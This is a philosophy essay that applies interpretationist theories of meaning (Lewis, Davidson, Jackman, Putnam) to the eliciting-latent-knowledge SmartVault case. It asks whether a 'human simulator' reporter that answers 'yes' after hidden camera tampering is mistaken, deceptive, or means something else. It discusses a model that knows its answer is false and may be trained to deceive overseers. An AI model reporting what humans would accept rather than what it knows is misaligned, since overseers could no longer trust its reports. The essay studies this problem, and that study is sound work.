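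A difference in the base allows their answers to differ in content but does not guarantee that they do. A guard with good eyesight and a short-sighted guard are disposed to say different things about a distant pedestal, but both mean the same thing by "diamond". The constraints still have to determine whether the simulator is more like the short-sighted guard or the anthropologist who writes down what the village says.

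Someone might object that an unmanifested disposition is not behavior. Behavior is an appealing starting point partly because anyone can observe it, but nobody can observe what the walker would have told a hunter who was never there. We can only infer it, using a theory that already credits her with beliefs. Dispositions would then bring back the hidden inner facts that behavior was supposed to replace.

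This objection has some force when the subject is a person, since nobody can rerun the afternoon with a hunter added, but much less when the subject is a trained network. Once training ends and the engineers freeze the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted), anyone with a copy can give it an input and read the output. If the network chooses its outputs partly at random, a tester can run it many times and record the frequencies. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody could really collect all the facts about Lewis's Karl, but that for an AI system we can know "what it would do under various different conditions". A tester can find out what a reporter would do in a case of theft without a real theft, because the predictor takes a plan of action as input and the tester can write a plan and run it.

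Being able to run the network on any input does not tell an engineer which kind of reporter she has. Suppose she gives it a complicated plan, the forecast video shows a diamond, and the reporter answers "yes". A translator would give this answer if the diamond were safe, and a simulator would give it whether or not the diamond was safe. To tell which she has, she would need to know independently what the plan does to the diamond, and she built the reporter because she couldn't work that out. There can still be a fact that distinguishes the two, even if she can't recognize it.

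It is harder to decide which inputs count as possible. The reporter reads the predictor's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. A tester could also feed it lists of numbers that no video and plan would produce. Its answers to these seem no more relevant to what it means than the words a surgeon might elicit from a patient by stimulating the brain with an electrode. Lederman and Mahowald require a sufficiently wide array of circumstances, but they don't specify a limit. One natural limit is to count only activations that the predictor would produce for some video and some plan. The undetectable theft falls well within that limit, since cases of this kind are why the vault needs a reporter.

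Dispositions to change one's mind may also matter. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a subject believes something only if it can give up the belief in response to strong evidence against it. To the worry that a network with frozen weights can't do this, the paper replies that language models adapt to information in the prompt. Both reporters can also change their answers. The translator switches to "no" when the predictor registers a theft, while the simulator switches only when the video or the plan contains something that would change a human's mind. This seems to count against the simulator's answers expressing beliefs about the diamond if the simulator ignores the predictor's evidence, but not if it lacks that evidence. A guard who watches a doctored video still believes that the diamond is safe, even though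 he cannot respond to evidence that never reaches him. Whether the simulator ignores the evidence or lacks it depends on whether the predictor is part of the system we are interpreting.

### Where the system ends

Because the reporter shares part of the predictor's computation, an interpreter could draw the boundary of the system in at least the following places.

| System | What it receives | What it does |
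|---|---|---|
| The reporter alone | The predictor's activations and a question | Answers |
| The predictor and reporter | The first part of a video, a plan and a question | Forecasts the rest of the video and answers |
| The whole SmartVault | Camera footage and questions | Forecasts, answers, chooses plans and moves the actuators |

The choice of system affects both what evidence the system has and how much behavior an interpretation must fit. If the reporter is the whole system, the predictor's activations are its sensory input, so its evidence includes everything the predictor has inferred about a theft. If the system includes the predictor, the activations are internal states and the evidence is the video and the plan. The reporter alone only answers questions, while the larger systems also do other things, some of which depend on where the diamond really is.

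Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and covered the lens with a screen that displays one, so the predictor's forecast video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. If the plan also has a robot arm pull the screen away, the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal. If the thief had put up the screen but left the diamond, the predictor would forecast a diamond after the same step. A model can thus correctly predict the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not occur. Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch the most likely sign that a model knows its answer is wrong.

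Lewis's complaint that Davidson relies too much on speech matters here. An interpreter who neglects a human speaker's nonverbal behavior wastes evidence but may not go far wrong, since people's words and deeds usually agree. In the vault, though, the simulator's answers are the one kind of behavior that never reflects a hidden theft. An interpreter who started from the sentences the system seems to hold true would start from the least informative evidence available.

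Lewis's first step considers everything the system does. Suppose that the SmartVault's actuators feed an old recording to the monitor while a thief walks out. For this to be sensible, the vault must want the monitor to show a diamond and believe that the recording will make it do so. Lewis's rationalization principle thus supports attributing to the vault a belief about the tampering, even if its reporter denies any tampering. Lewis did not discuss machines like this, but the application is straightforward.

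The vault's choices reveal less about the diamond itself. The search scores plans only by their forecast videos, so it will pick the plan with the recording whether the thief takes the diamond or leaves it. To elicit a belief about the diamond's location, we would have to give the search a goal for which that location matters, such as filming the diamond wherever it is. With the same predictor, the vault would then point its cameras at a thief who had taken the diamond. But it's not clear whether this is a disposition of the existing vault or a fact about a different machine that someone could build from the same parts.

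The predictor's forecasts depend on where the diamond is, but it pursues no goal. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that for interpretationists beliefs and desires "come as a package deal", and they quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that definition, a system that only forecasts may carry information about the theft without believing anything. The case for attributing the belief that the diamond is gone is therefore strongest for a system that includes both the predictor and a search whose goal depends on the diamond.

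Interpretationism doesn't obviously require us to choose one system boundary. Suppose a water company's engineers are digging up a road to fix a leak while its press officer tells callers that there is no leak. The company knows about the leak, although the press officer may not, and we can interpret each of them without contradiction. Similarly, the SmartVault might have beliefs about tampering while its reporter has none, because a separate interpretation fits each system best.

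The wider boundary still doesn't settle what "yes" means. Suppose we conclude from the whole vault's other behavior that it believes the diamond is gone. Its "yes" is then insincere on the world reading and sincere on the answer reading. The woman's sorting of emeralds helped to show what she meant by "blue" because we could presume that she was trying to say what she thought. Whether we can presume the same of the vault is part of what we are trying to find out.

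### Whether language models believe anything

Philosophers have recently debated whether interpretationism implies that language models have beliefs and desires. None of the work described here discusses the two reporters, so the applications to the SmartVault below are inferences, made because the same questions about behavior and system boundaries arise there.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with an opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism. It holds that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written but has no attitudes of its own. A photocopy of a sentence about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because it is causally connected to what the author wrote, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning and argue that even new sentences can have it. For example,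 a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data might turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because its words and structure both come from human writing.

If a reporter's "yes" has only derivative meaning, then it means the same thing whether it comes from the translator or the simulator. Both learned the word from the same labelers, who used it to say that the diamond was there. The simulator's "yes" after a hidden theft is then false, like the reading of a broken thermometer. This supports the world reading for both reporters without attributing beliefs to either. However, it explains what the word means in the labelers' language, and interpretationism was supposed to explain what the system means by it.

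The second half of Lederman and Mahowald's paper argues that derivative meaning may not be enough. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably no one had used it for him before, so the model is unlikely to have copied the reference from its training data. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the reference comes from the people who rated the model's answers in training, its creators, the user or the reader. For example, they think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the prompt and no user had intended anything. A simpler explanation is that the model intends the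 name to stand for Robespierre, and on an interpretationist view the success of that explanation is evidence that the model has intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald claim only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have attitudes. They assume, without testing it systematically, that models can perform such tasks reliably. A reporter that can say only "yes" or "no" couldn't provide this kind of evidence anyway, since it can't introduce a name. In the published version of the paper, they add that interpretationism doesn't require beliefs to have any particular internal correlates, as long as the right patterns appear in the system's behavior as a whole. The amount and variety of behavior are therefore crucial here too, and a reporter considered alone has very little of either.

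Other philosophers reach firmer conclusions in both directions. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) argues directly from the fact that language models answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that they have beliefs and desires. That premise isn't neutral about what the reporters mean, because if the simulator's "yes" means that a human would say so, the simulator is answering a different question from the one the human asked about the diamond. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right about reporters too, neither "yes" has a literal meaning, so the two cannot differ in literal meaning. An interpretationist will reply that we can't rule out the intentions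 in advance, because whether a system has them depends on how well an interpretation that includes them fits its behavior.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They consider the objection that a model which only produces text has too few ways of acting to count as pursuing goals. They answer that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires, and that models now do much more than chat. A coding agent divides a task into steps, edits files, runs tests and tries something else when a test fails. We naturally describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code and a plan for changing it. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that its goals come from the user's prompt, and that it usually starts each session with no memory of the last. The SmartVault plans and acts, so by this standard it is a better candidate for interpretation than its reporter.

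Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in the prompt can produce very different behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a unified goal. They take this worry from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies but leave the question open. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess in one session has no desire to write the poem requested in another. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says differs from what it believes.

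The role-play view suggests that the simulator may be playing the part of a human labeler, which fits neither insincerity nor the answer reading. An actor who plays a guard and says "The diamond is safe" is talking about the diamond, not about what guards would say, but he doesn't assert the sentence, so he isn't lying if the prop is missing. We can tell an actor from a guard, though, because the actor also says and does other things offstage. A simulator that answers as the labeler would on every input shows no behavior outside the supposed role if we consider the reporter alone. If we include the predictor, its forecasts can show that the system is sensitive to the theft outside that role. An interpretationist who wants to call the simulator an actor therefore has to interpret the reporter and predictor together.

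Perhaps the character, rather than the performer, has the beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses "characters", the person-like things with seemingly stable dispositions that language models simulate. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that these exist only in the user's imagination, because several models may help produce one character's side of a conversation. Keeling and Street argue against this. If a simulated labeler could have beliefs, then the simulator's "yes" might be a sincere statement of a false belief held by the labeler, not the vault. But a character that only answers "yes" or "no" about a diamond gives an interpreter little reason to posit a believer.

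In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests a different boundary for chatbots. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. He describes this entity as having "quasi-beliefs". According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way interpretationists define a belief, but he stipulates the definition rather than offering it as a theory of what belief is. This lets people discuss how to interpret machines without first agreeing on whether machines have minds. The reporters remain just as hard to interpret, because we can ask whether the simulator quasi-believes that the diamond is there or that a human would say so. The conversational boundary also suits the reporters poorly, because each question in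 the SmartVault stands alone and a single run gives only one answer. If dispositions to answer other questions matter, the natural thing to interpret is the trained network that would give all those answers.

In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers asks whether language models, whose original task is to predict words, have attitudes mainly about words or also about the world. This question closely resembles the choice between the answer reading and the world reading. He calls it "tricky", but thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world. He adds that representing the world is easier for them because they use human language and arguably inherit its meanings. His point about structure supports attributing representations of the theft to the SmartVault's predictor, which has to keep track of the room to forecast the video. It gives less support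 to the world reading of the simulator's answers, because the simulator uses the predictor's work only to determine what a human would see. His point about inherited meanings applies to both reporters, since they learned "yes" from the same people.

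## Charity and the choice between a false answer and a different meaning

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, described holding a sentence true as "the vector of two forces", what the speaker means and what she believes. An interpreter who attributes a different belief to the speaker can usually still fit the evidence by also attributing a different meaning to the sentence.

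That is why interpreters could disagree about whether the woman who calls emeralds "blue" means green or is wrong about their color. Each interpretation makes either her use of the word or her belief unusual, and charity doesn't automatically favor the one that makes her right. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson wanted interpreters to make a speaker as intelligible as possible, and sometimes attributing a false belief does that better than attributing a true one.

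In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat have their smaller mast in different positions, and he may have mistaken one for the other. But if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, it is more plausible that he uses "yawl" a little differently from you. In fog, you would presumably think he had made a mistake. Davidson says that no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to locate a disagreement in beliefs rather than in concepts, but he thinks that what a speaker could see can make one choice more reasonable.

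When the human simulator says "yes" after a hidden theft, an interpreter faces the same choice between a false answer and an unexpected meaning. Davidson and the other philosophers of charity wrote about people, so the verdicts on the vault below are inferences from their principles.

### Scoring the two readings

Suppose an engineer tests both reporters on 1,000 training cases and then on 100 new ones. In the training cases, nobody tampers with the camera. The diamond is sometimes missing, but anyone watching can see when it is. (Christiano and colleagues also allow obvious tampering in training, but people would see through it, so the scores would not change.) Of the new cases, 80 are like the training cases. In the other 20, a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it, so a human watching would say it is there.

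The engineer counts an answer as correct on a reading if it is true when read that way. On the world reading, "No" means that the diamond is not there, and on the answer reading, it means that a human watching would say the diamond is not there.

| Reporter | Reading | Training cases | New cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | World | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 1,100 |
| Direct translator | Answer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 | 1,080 |
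| Human simulator | World | 1,000 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 | 1,080 |
| Human simulator | Answer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 1,100 |

One version of charity tells the interpreter to choose the reading with the highest score. N. L. Wilson, who coined the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959, proposed such a rule for names. As Jackman explains it in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (2003), a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Jackman extends the rule to all of a speaker's words at once, and to everything she is committed to, including things she takes for granted but never says.

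This rule assigns the world reading to the translator's answers and the answer reading to the simulator's. The reporters therefore differ in content, and if the base includes dispositions, they differed throughout training. Yet both are right in all 1,100 cases. The simulator's answers make no false claims about the diamond, because they were only ever about what people would say. So even though the diamond is still gone, the simulator no longer has the fault that worried Christiano and colleagues.

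A single tampered case is enough to break the tie, so the number of tampered cases doesn't affect this result. The result does depend on the rule's requirement that the interpreter maximize true beliefs. Jackman points out that giving a speaker the most true beliefs differs from giving her mostly true beliefs, and that Davidson's arguments support only the second. On the world reading, the simulator is right in 1,080 of 1,100 cases, or about 98 percent, which is clearly not massive error. An interpreter who requires only that a speaker be right about most things can therefore accept either reading for either reporter.

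### The trouble with maximizing truth

A rule that always chooses the highest-scoring interpretation makes it too hard for a system to be wrong. For example, the readings of a thermometer that runs two degrees high are all correct if "20" means 18 degrees, and so on. For any system that follows a consistent rule, an interpreter can find some condition that the outputs track perfectly and say that they mean that condition. A penalty for unnatural meanings would exclude some of these interpretations, but a rule that only maximizes the score doesn't include one.

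Jackman considers a human version of the problem, in which a man walking down the street often feels drops from air conditioners and says "It is raining". If "rain" meant either rain or condensation from air conditioners, more of his remarks would be true, but we naturally think that he is mistaken. Jackman replies that the interpreter should weigh commitments as well as count them. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that one of them was false. The man is also committed to "Rain doesn't come from air conditioners", and he would give up his remark about the weather before he gave up that belief. The broader meaning of "rain" would make a few casual remarks true but would make this more firmly held belief false.

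Christiano and colleagues also want to ask a reporter many other questions, including whether the camera shows what is actually happening in the room. If we ask the simulator whether people can be wrong about where a diamond is, it says "yes", because people would. But if "the diamond is there" means, in its language, that a human would say the diamond is there, then its answer implies that people can say the diamond is there when they would not say so, which is absurd. As in the case of the rain, the simulator's other answers seem to rule out the odd meaning.

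But an interpreter can defend the answer reading by keeping the ordinary meanings of the words and putting an unspoken "a human would say that" in front of every answer. The anthropologist's notes work this way, since "witch" still means witch in them. The simulator's answer about human error is then true as well, since people would say they can be wrong. All its other answers also come out true, however many questions we ask.

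Jackman's test of what a speaker would give up doesn't help either. If we tell a labeler that someone has hacked the camera, she withdraws her claim that the diamond is there and keeps her belief that cameras can mislead. A good simulator changes its answers in the same way, because it predicts hers. The simulator will therefore share any disposition that shows she is talking about the diamond, as long as that disposition affects her answers.

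The dispute is therefore over whether the simulator holds the sentence "The diamond is there" true or merely reports that people do. Wilson's principle takes the sentences a speaker holds true as given and assigns meanings to their words. Jackman stresses that it was never meant to identify those sentences. If we grant that the simulator holds the sentence true, its many other answers support the ordinary meaning, and its 20 answers about the hidden thefts are mistakes. Without that assumption, the principle can't be applied. The answer reading won in the table because the table treated "yes" as a bare signal, which an interpreter may match with whatever condition fits best.

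### An interpreter who is fooled too

The engineer who filled in the table knew about the 20 thefts, but a real interpreter might not. Davidson's interpreter assigns truth conditions that obtain "in our own opinion" when the speaker holds a sentence true. This version of charity starts from agreement with the interpreter, who may be wrong.

Suppose that she has seen only the videos and believes that the diamond is there in all 20 cases. She gives the simulator 100 of 100 on the world reading, because it says "yes" whenever she thinks the diamond is there, and 100 of 100 on the answer reading. She gives the translator 80 of 100 on both. The scores no longer help her choose between the readings, because she thinks the diamond is there in exactly the cases in which a human would say so. But they do make the simulator look better informed than the translator. She would most naturally conclude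 that both reporters are talking about the diamond and that the translator is sometimes wrong. Charity as agreement thus favors the simulator when the interpreter is fooled, just as training on mistaken labels does.

Davidson didn't tell interpreters to count anyone who disagrees with them as wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the talk of maximizing agreement misleading. His interpreter considers what she would believe in the speaker's position and uses anything else she knows about the speaker. An engineer who knows that the translator uses everything the predictor has inferred should realize that the translator's 20 unexpected answers may reflect something she missed. She might treat them as a reason to inspect the camera. But if she has no independent way to find out what happened, this only makes her less sure which reporter to believe.

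Anyone who thinks that interpretation determines content faces a worse problem. Suppose that the interpreter learns about the thefts a week later. Her score for the simulator on the world reading falls to 80, and the answer reading now fits it better. But learning about the thefts surely didn't change what the simulator meant last week. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make a related point about human subjects in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They write that charity, on a common-sense understanding, is "in the eye of the beholder", so three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence will interpret the same woman in three different ways. If all three interpretations satisfy the constraints, the physical facts and the constraints don't determine what she thinks.

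An interpretationist can answer that the interpretation that determines content must fit all the facts, including the thefts. Content then no longer depends on what the interpreter happens to know. But if the interpreter is right about everything, agreement with her is the same as truth, so the scores are again those in the first table.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider whether decision theory could replace some of this personal judgment. A mathematical result shows that if someone's preferences are orderly enough, an interpreter can use them to work out how probable she thinks various things are and how much she wants them. They argue that existing theories of this kind leave the correct interpretation open, don't apply to ordinary people, or rely on information the interpreter cannot have. The method also suits the reporters poorly, because each only chooses between "yes" and "no". After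 a hidden theft, "yes" is a sensible choice both for a system that wants to match human answers and for one that wants to tell the truth about the diamond but has a false belief about it.

### What the reporter ought to believe

Under Lewis's principle of charity, we judge a subject's beliefs against his own evidence. If a guard says "yes" after watching a doctored video, we can therefore interpret his answer as false without treating him as unreasonable, and we have no reason to give it another meaning.

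A simple device that received only the finished video and the plan could be like the guard, even if it answered every question as the simulator would. If it had beliefs at all, Lewis's charity would let us treat it as honestly mistaken about the diamond. The SmartVault's simulator is different because it is attached to the predictor. If the system is the reporter alone, the predictor's activations are evidence of the theft. If the system includes the predictor, its current evidence is only the video and the plan, but Lewis also counts a subject's whole "life history of evidence and training", and the predictor has trained on a great many videos and plans. This combined evidence supports the conclusion that someone will tamper with the camera, since the predictor reached that conclusion from it. In both cases, then, the system ought to believe that the diamond is gone.

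This verdict is about belief, and Lewis needs other principles to get from belief to meaning. Under his manifestation principle, answers should normally express beliefs. On the world reading, the simulator says "yes" while believing the diamond is gone. On the answer reading, it says what it believes, since it also believes that a human would say the diamond is there. This counts in favor of the answer reading unless the system has a special reason to deceive, which training may have given it. If the system wanted above all to answer as people would, it would have a reason to say "yes", in the ordinary sense, even when it knew the diamond had been stolen.

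Lewis's charity avoids the scoring's assumption that an interpretation with more true answers is always better. But it allows two interpretations of the attached simulator. The simulator may be lying about the diamond to match people, or telling the truth about what people would say. The simple device could also be making an honest mistake, even though it gives exactly the same answers.

### Putting oneself in the reporter's place

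The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a rival to charity called the principle of humanity. According to Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy*, an interpreter following this principle assumes that what a speaker thinks and wants hangs together and has some link with the world, and credits the speaker with whatever attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Jackman thinks Lewis's version of charity is very similar, because Lewis also asks what we would have believed in Karl's place.

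In the vault, however, the two principles can lead to different interpretations. Under Lewis's charity, we attribute the beliefs that the evidence supports, whereas under humanity we attribute the beliefs a person would form from it. A person given the predictor's activations couldn't read such an enormous list of numbers, so she would rely on the video and wrongly conclude that the diamond was there. If we imagine ourselves in the simulator's place this way, its "yes" is a sincere mistake about the diamond. We could instead imagine having the predictor's abilities as well as its data. Then we would know about the theft and might say "yes" only because we had learned that people reward that answer, which would be a lie, but still one about the diamond.

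So humanity supports the world reading whether we imagine an ignorant person or a dishonest one. It is harder to apply to the translator. A person who could not read the activations would never have said "no", so we can make sense of the translator's answer only by imagining someone with abilities no person has. An interpreter may also wonder how much of the reporter's situation to imagine. Somebody who sat in a closed room, received only numbers and earned a reward for pressing one of two buttons might form beliefs about the numbers and buttons and never think of a diamond.

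Another weakness of all these exercises is that we assume the reporter speaks English as we do. Jackman imagines a hiker who suddenly meets a bear. By putting ourselves in her place, we can guess what she believes and wants, but we learn nothing about what "bear" means in her language. Similarly, when we imagine ourselves answering "yes" to a question about a diamond, we use our own language, in which "yes" means that the diamond is there. That assumption about the reporter's language is largely why humanity supports the world reading.

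### Whether English settles the matter

Perhaps we are entitled to that assumption. The questioner asks in English whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and in English "yes" means that it is. We don't usually let a speaker's errors change what the words mean. Jackman discusses the philosopher Tyler Burge's example of a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints. We could make all his beliefs true by taking his word "arthritis" to mean some wider group of ailments, but most people would say he means arthritis and is wrong about it. His community's use of the word determines what he means.

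By this standard, the simulator's 20 answers about the stolen diamond are false. But the simulator may not belong to the community in the way that the man does. Jackman argues that shared usage determines what the man means because of the man's own commitments. When a doctor corrects him, he agrees that he said something false. He also believes what doctors tell him about arthritis, which would make little sense if he used the word for something else. A good simulator that could converse would give the same replies to a doctor's correction, because it would predict what a person would say. Its behavior would fit both a speaker who defers to the community about the meaning of a word and a system that defers to the community about everything, including whether the diamond is there.

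Lewis's account of convention gives a stricter test of membership. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, notes that Lewis at first required only a convention of truthfulness, and later a convention of truthfulness and trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that to be truthful in a language is to utter a sentence only if one believes what it means, and to be trusting is to believe what the sentences one hears mean. A community has the convention if:

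- everyone is truthful and trusting in the language;
- everyone believes that the others are;
- this belief gives each person a reason to be truthful and trusting too;
- people generally prefer general conformity to slightly less than general conformity;
- some other language could have served the same purpose;
- everyone knows all this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, adapts the account to the meaning of a single sentence. On this version, a sentence means that p in a group only if members who utter it ordinarily believe that p and members who hear it ordinarily come to believe that p.

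The hearers' half of this convention is easy to apply to the vault. When either reporter says "yes", hearers come to believe that the diamond is there, not merely that someone watching would say so. This supports the world reading for both reporters. Adding trust to the convention matters here because what the hearers do is much clearer than what the reporter believes. Their trust may be weaker in the hard cases, when they suspect that they have a simulator, but they are then doubting whether "yes" is true while still giving it its ordinary meaning.

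The speakers' half is harder. A party to the convention must have beliefs about what the others believe and expect, and these must give it a reason to speak truthfully. Lewis describes being truthful as trying never to utter sentences that are not true in the language, in a passage quoted in *Lewis on languages and language* (2009). Nothing in the design of either reporter guarantees that it tries to do this. The translator's answers are true, but a system can give true answers without trying to, as an accurate thermometer does. Training gave both reporters their habit of matching labels, and could have done so without giving either any expectations about its listeners. So unless we have other grounds for crediting the translator with the right attitudes, it has no better claim than the simulator to be a party to the convention. The case for membership is better if the system includes a predictor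 and a planner, because it may then represent what its listeners will believe and do. But a party must also be truthful, and whether the simulator is truthful depends on what its "yes" means.

The answer reading is poorly supported whether or not the reporter is a party to the convention. If the reporter is outside it, its "yes" can still have the meaning that English speakers gave the word, as a "yes" in a recorded announcement does. If the reporter is a party, it must share a language with its listeners, who use "yes" to mean that the diamond is there. The answer reading could become conventional only if those listeners expected answers about what people would say.

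The simulator's "yes" could acquire a new meaning without any change inside the simulator. A company might sell the same simulator as a tool for predicting how a jury would react to a video. Buyers who heard "yes" would conclude that a jury would believe the diamond was there, and in time "yes" would come to mean that to them. The engineers at the vault could come to interpret "yes" in the same way if they discovered which reporter they had.

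Public meaning is therefore a good standard for judging whether a reporter has misled its users, but a doubtful guide to what the reporter itself believes or means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought shared conventions were useful but in principle dispensable. In his view, a speaker's words mean what she intends them to mean, provided her audience can recognize the intention. In a different paper, Jackman objects to Lewis's account, which explains a shared language by the attitudes of the people who use it. That account requires the contents of those attitudes to be settled independently of the language, and Jackman argues that this requirement conflicts with the natural assumption that we share a language at all. His worry is especially serious for the reporters because, apart from the words a simulator learned from its labelers, its answers give an interpreter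 almost nothing from which to work out what it thinks about diamonds.

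## Naturalness and shared causes as reasons to prefer the world

On the 1,000 training cases alone, the world reading and the answer reading each fit both reporters perfectly. Lewis would take such a tie to mean that a constraint was missing.

This tie disappears once the base includes what the reporters would say about a hidden theft, but new ones are easy to make up. Suppose we read the translator's "yes" as meaning that either the diamond is there or the pharaohs still rule Egypt. This reading fits every answer the translator will ever give, but nobody would take it seriously. An interpretationist needs some reason to reject it, and the same reason might count against the answer reading.

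### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, used results from mathematical logic to argue that almost any theory can be interpreted so that it is true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks the argument needs very little of that mathematics. To interpret a theory, we assign a thing to each name and a set of things to each predicate. A consistent theory is true of some collection of things. If the world contains at least as many things, we can match each thing in the collection with a different thing in the world and transfer the assignments. The theory is then true of the world, whatever else the world is like.

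For example, we can treat each of the 1,100 vault cases as a thing, and "the diamond is there" as a predicate that applies to some of them. If the predicate can stand for any set of cases, we can choose exactly those in which the reporter says "yes", which makes all its answers true. We could do the same for a reporter that answered by tossing a coin.

A milder version of the argument changes what the words refer to but not whether any sentence is true, as in Davidson's reinterpretation of "Rome". PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* gives an example in which "cat" applies to cherries, with compensating changes elsewhere. The stronger version matters more for the reporters because it rules out error.

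Putnam blamed the apparent indeterminacy of reference on the assumption that truth is a relation between sentences and a world independent of how we verify them. He did not conclude that our words refer to nothing in particular, and proposed instead that understanding a sentence means mastering the ways of verifying it. If this is right, the two readings of "yes" are closer than they seemed, since the labelers verify that the diamond is there by watching the video. The readings still differ, because people could also open the vault and look. But if no investigation could ever reveal the theft, a verificationist would find it hard to say what the simulator had got wrong.

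Lewis kept the independent world and proposed another constraint, that some properties are better candidates for meaning than others because they mark real similarities. He ranks being silver above being metal, being metal above being green, and being green above being grue. (In the usual definition, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then.) Countless sets whose members have nothing in common, like the cases in which a coin happened to land heads, rank far below these. For Lewis, the most natural properties are fundamental physical ones such as mass and charge, and any other property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to them.

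*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that naturalness is a requirement in addition to fit, and an interpreter has to balance the two. A speaker can still mean something unnatural if there is good enough reason to interpret them that way. For example, the word "grue" means grue, even though grue is an unnatural property.

In *New Work*, a 1983 paper on natural properties, Lewis makes a comparison for another purpose that helps to rank the two readings of "yes". The region around a hot skillet contains rapidly moving molecules. It also contains whatever plays the role of heat, which in our world is molecular motion but might have been some kind of fluid. Lewis considers the property of containing moving molecules fairly natural, and the property of containing whatever plays the role of heat much less so, because many different things could play that role, and which one does depends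 partly on what happens elsewhere.

A scene can have the property that a human watching it would say the diamond is there. This property has both defects. A diamond, a glass copy or a screen over the lens could each give a scene the property, and whether they do depends on people who may be nowhere near the vault. Its definition is also longer than that of the diamond's being there, because it mentions the diamond and adds a human, a video and a judgment. Lewis's standard therefore seems to favor the world reading.

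Putnam objected to the theory that a word refers to whatever causes us to use it in a certain way. He said that this is "just adding more theory", because anyone who can reinterpret "diamond" can also reinterpret "causes" so that the causal theory is true along with everything else. He could make the same objection to proposals that rely on the word "natural".

Lewis answers that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The interpretation must actually assign natural properties to our words, and it isn't enough for it to make our statements about naturalness true. Similarly, a driver obeys a speed limit by slowing down, not by deciding that "fifty" means ninety. Lewis admits that a skeptic can keep asking what fixes the meaning of the words in this answer, but he thinks the answer can be true even if it doesn't win the argument.

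The same answer applies to Putnam's objection to using dispositions. He argued that facts about what we would observe in other circumstances can't narrow down the interpretations, because sentences about what would happen need interpreting too. But the base contains the reporter's dispositions themselves, and the reporter doesn't have to describe them.

Lewis's solution requires the world to have a structure of its own. Van Fraassen, in a later paper also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this commitment "anti-nominalism", the view that classes are real and that some are natural while others are arbitrary. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, thinks it would be hard to plausibly deny any such distinction. He also finds Lewis's reply to Putnam wholly persuasive, because the constraint is part of a theorist's account of a speaker from the outside, and the speaker doesn't have to believe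 it. This is especially clear in the vault case, where the reporter has no views about naturalness.

### Stalnaker's doubts

Stalnaker doubts that naturalness can decide between interpretations when we are interpreting behavior rather than a language. A language has predicates, and we can ask how natural the property assigned to each one is. It is not clear what naturalness would constrain if we start with a pattern of behavior. A reporter's output is a "yes" or a "no", which contains no predicates. We could use the predicates in the question, but only by assuming that the reporter means the same by them as the questioner does, which is what we wanted to find out.

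Lewis knew that a version of Putnam's problem arises for thought as well as language. He calls two possible worlds equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both, and he shows that we can swap what a subject believes and wants about equivalent worlds without making the interpretation fit any worse. The vault supplies an example. Let the subject's evidence be the video and the plan, and suppose that two worlds are compatible with them. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and put a screen over the lens. Now consider two interpretations:

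- the subject is 99 percent confident that the diamond is safe, and gives safety a value of 1 and theft a value of 0;
- the subject is 99 percent confident that the diamond is gone, and gives theft a value of 1 and safety a value of 0.

The expected value is 0.99 in both cases. If we make the same swap everywhere, the two interpretations justify exactly the same behavior after the same evidence. Lewis says that the remedy, like his answer to Putnam, needs natural properties.

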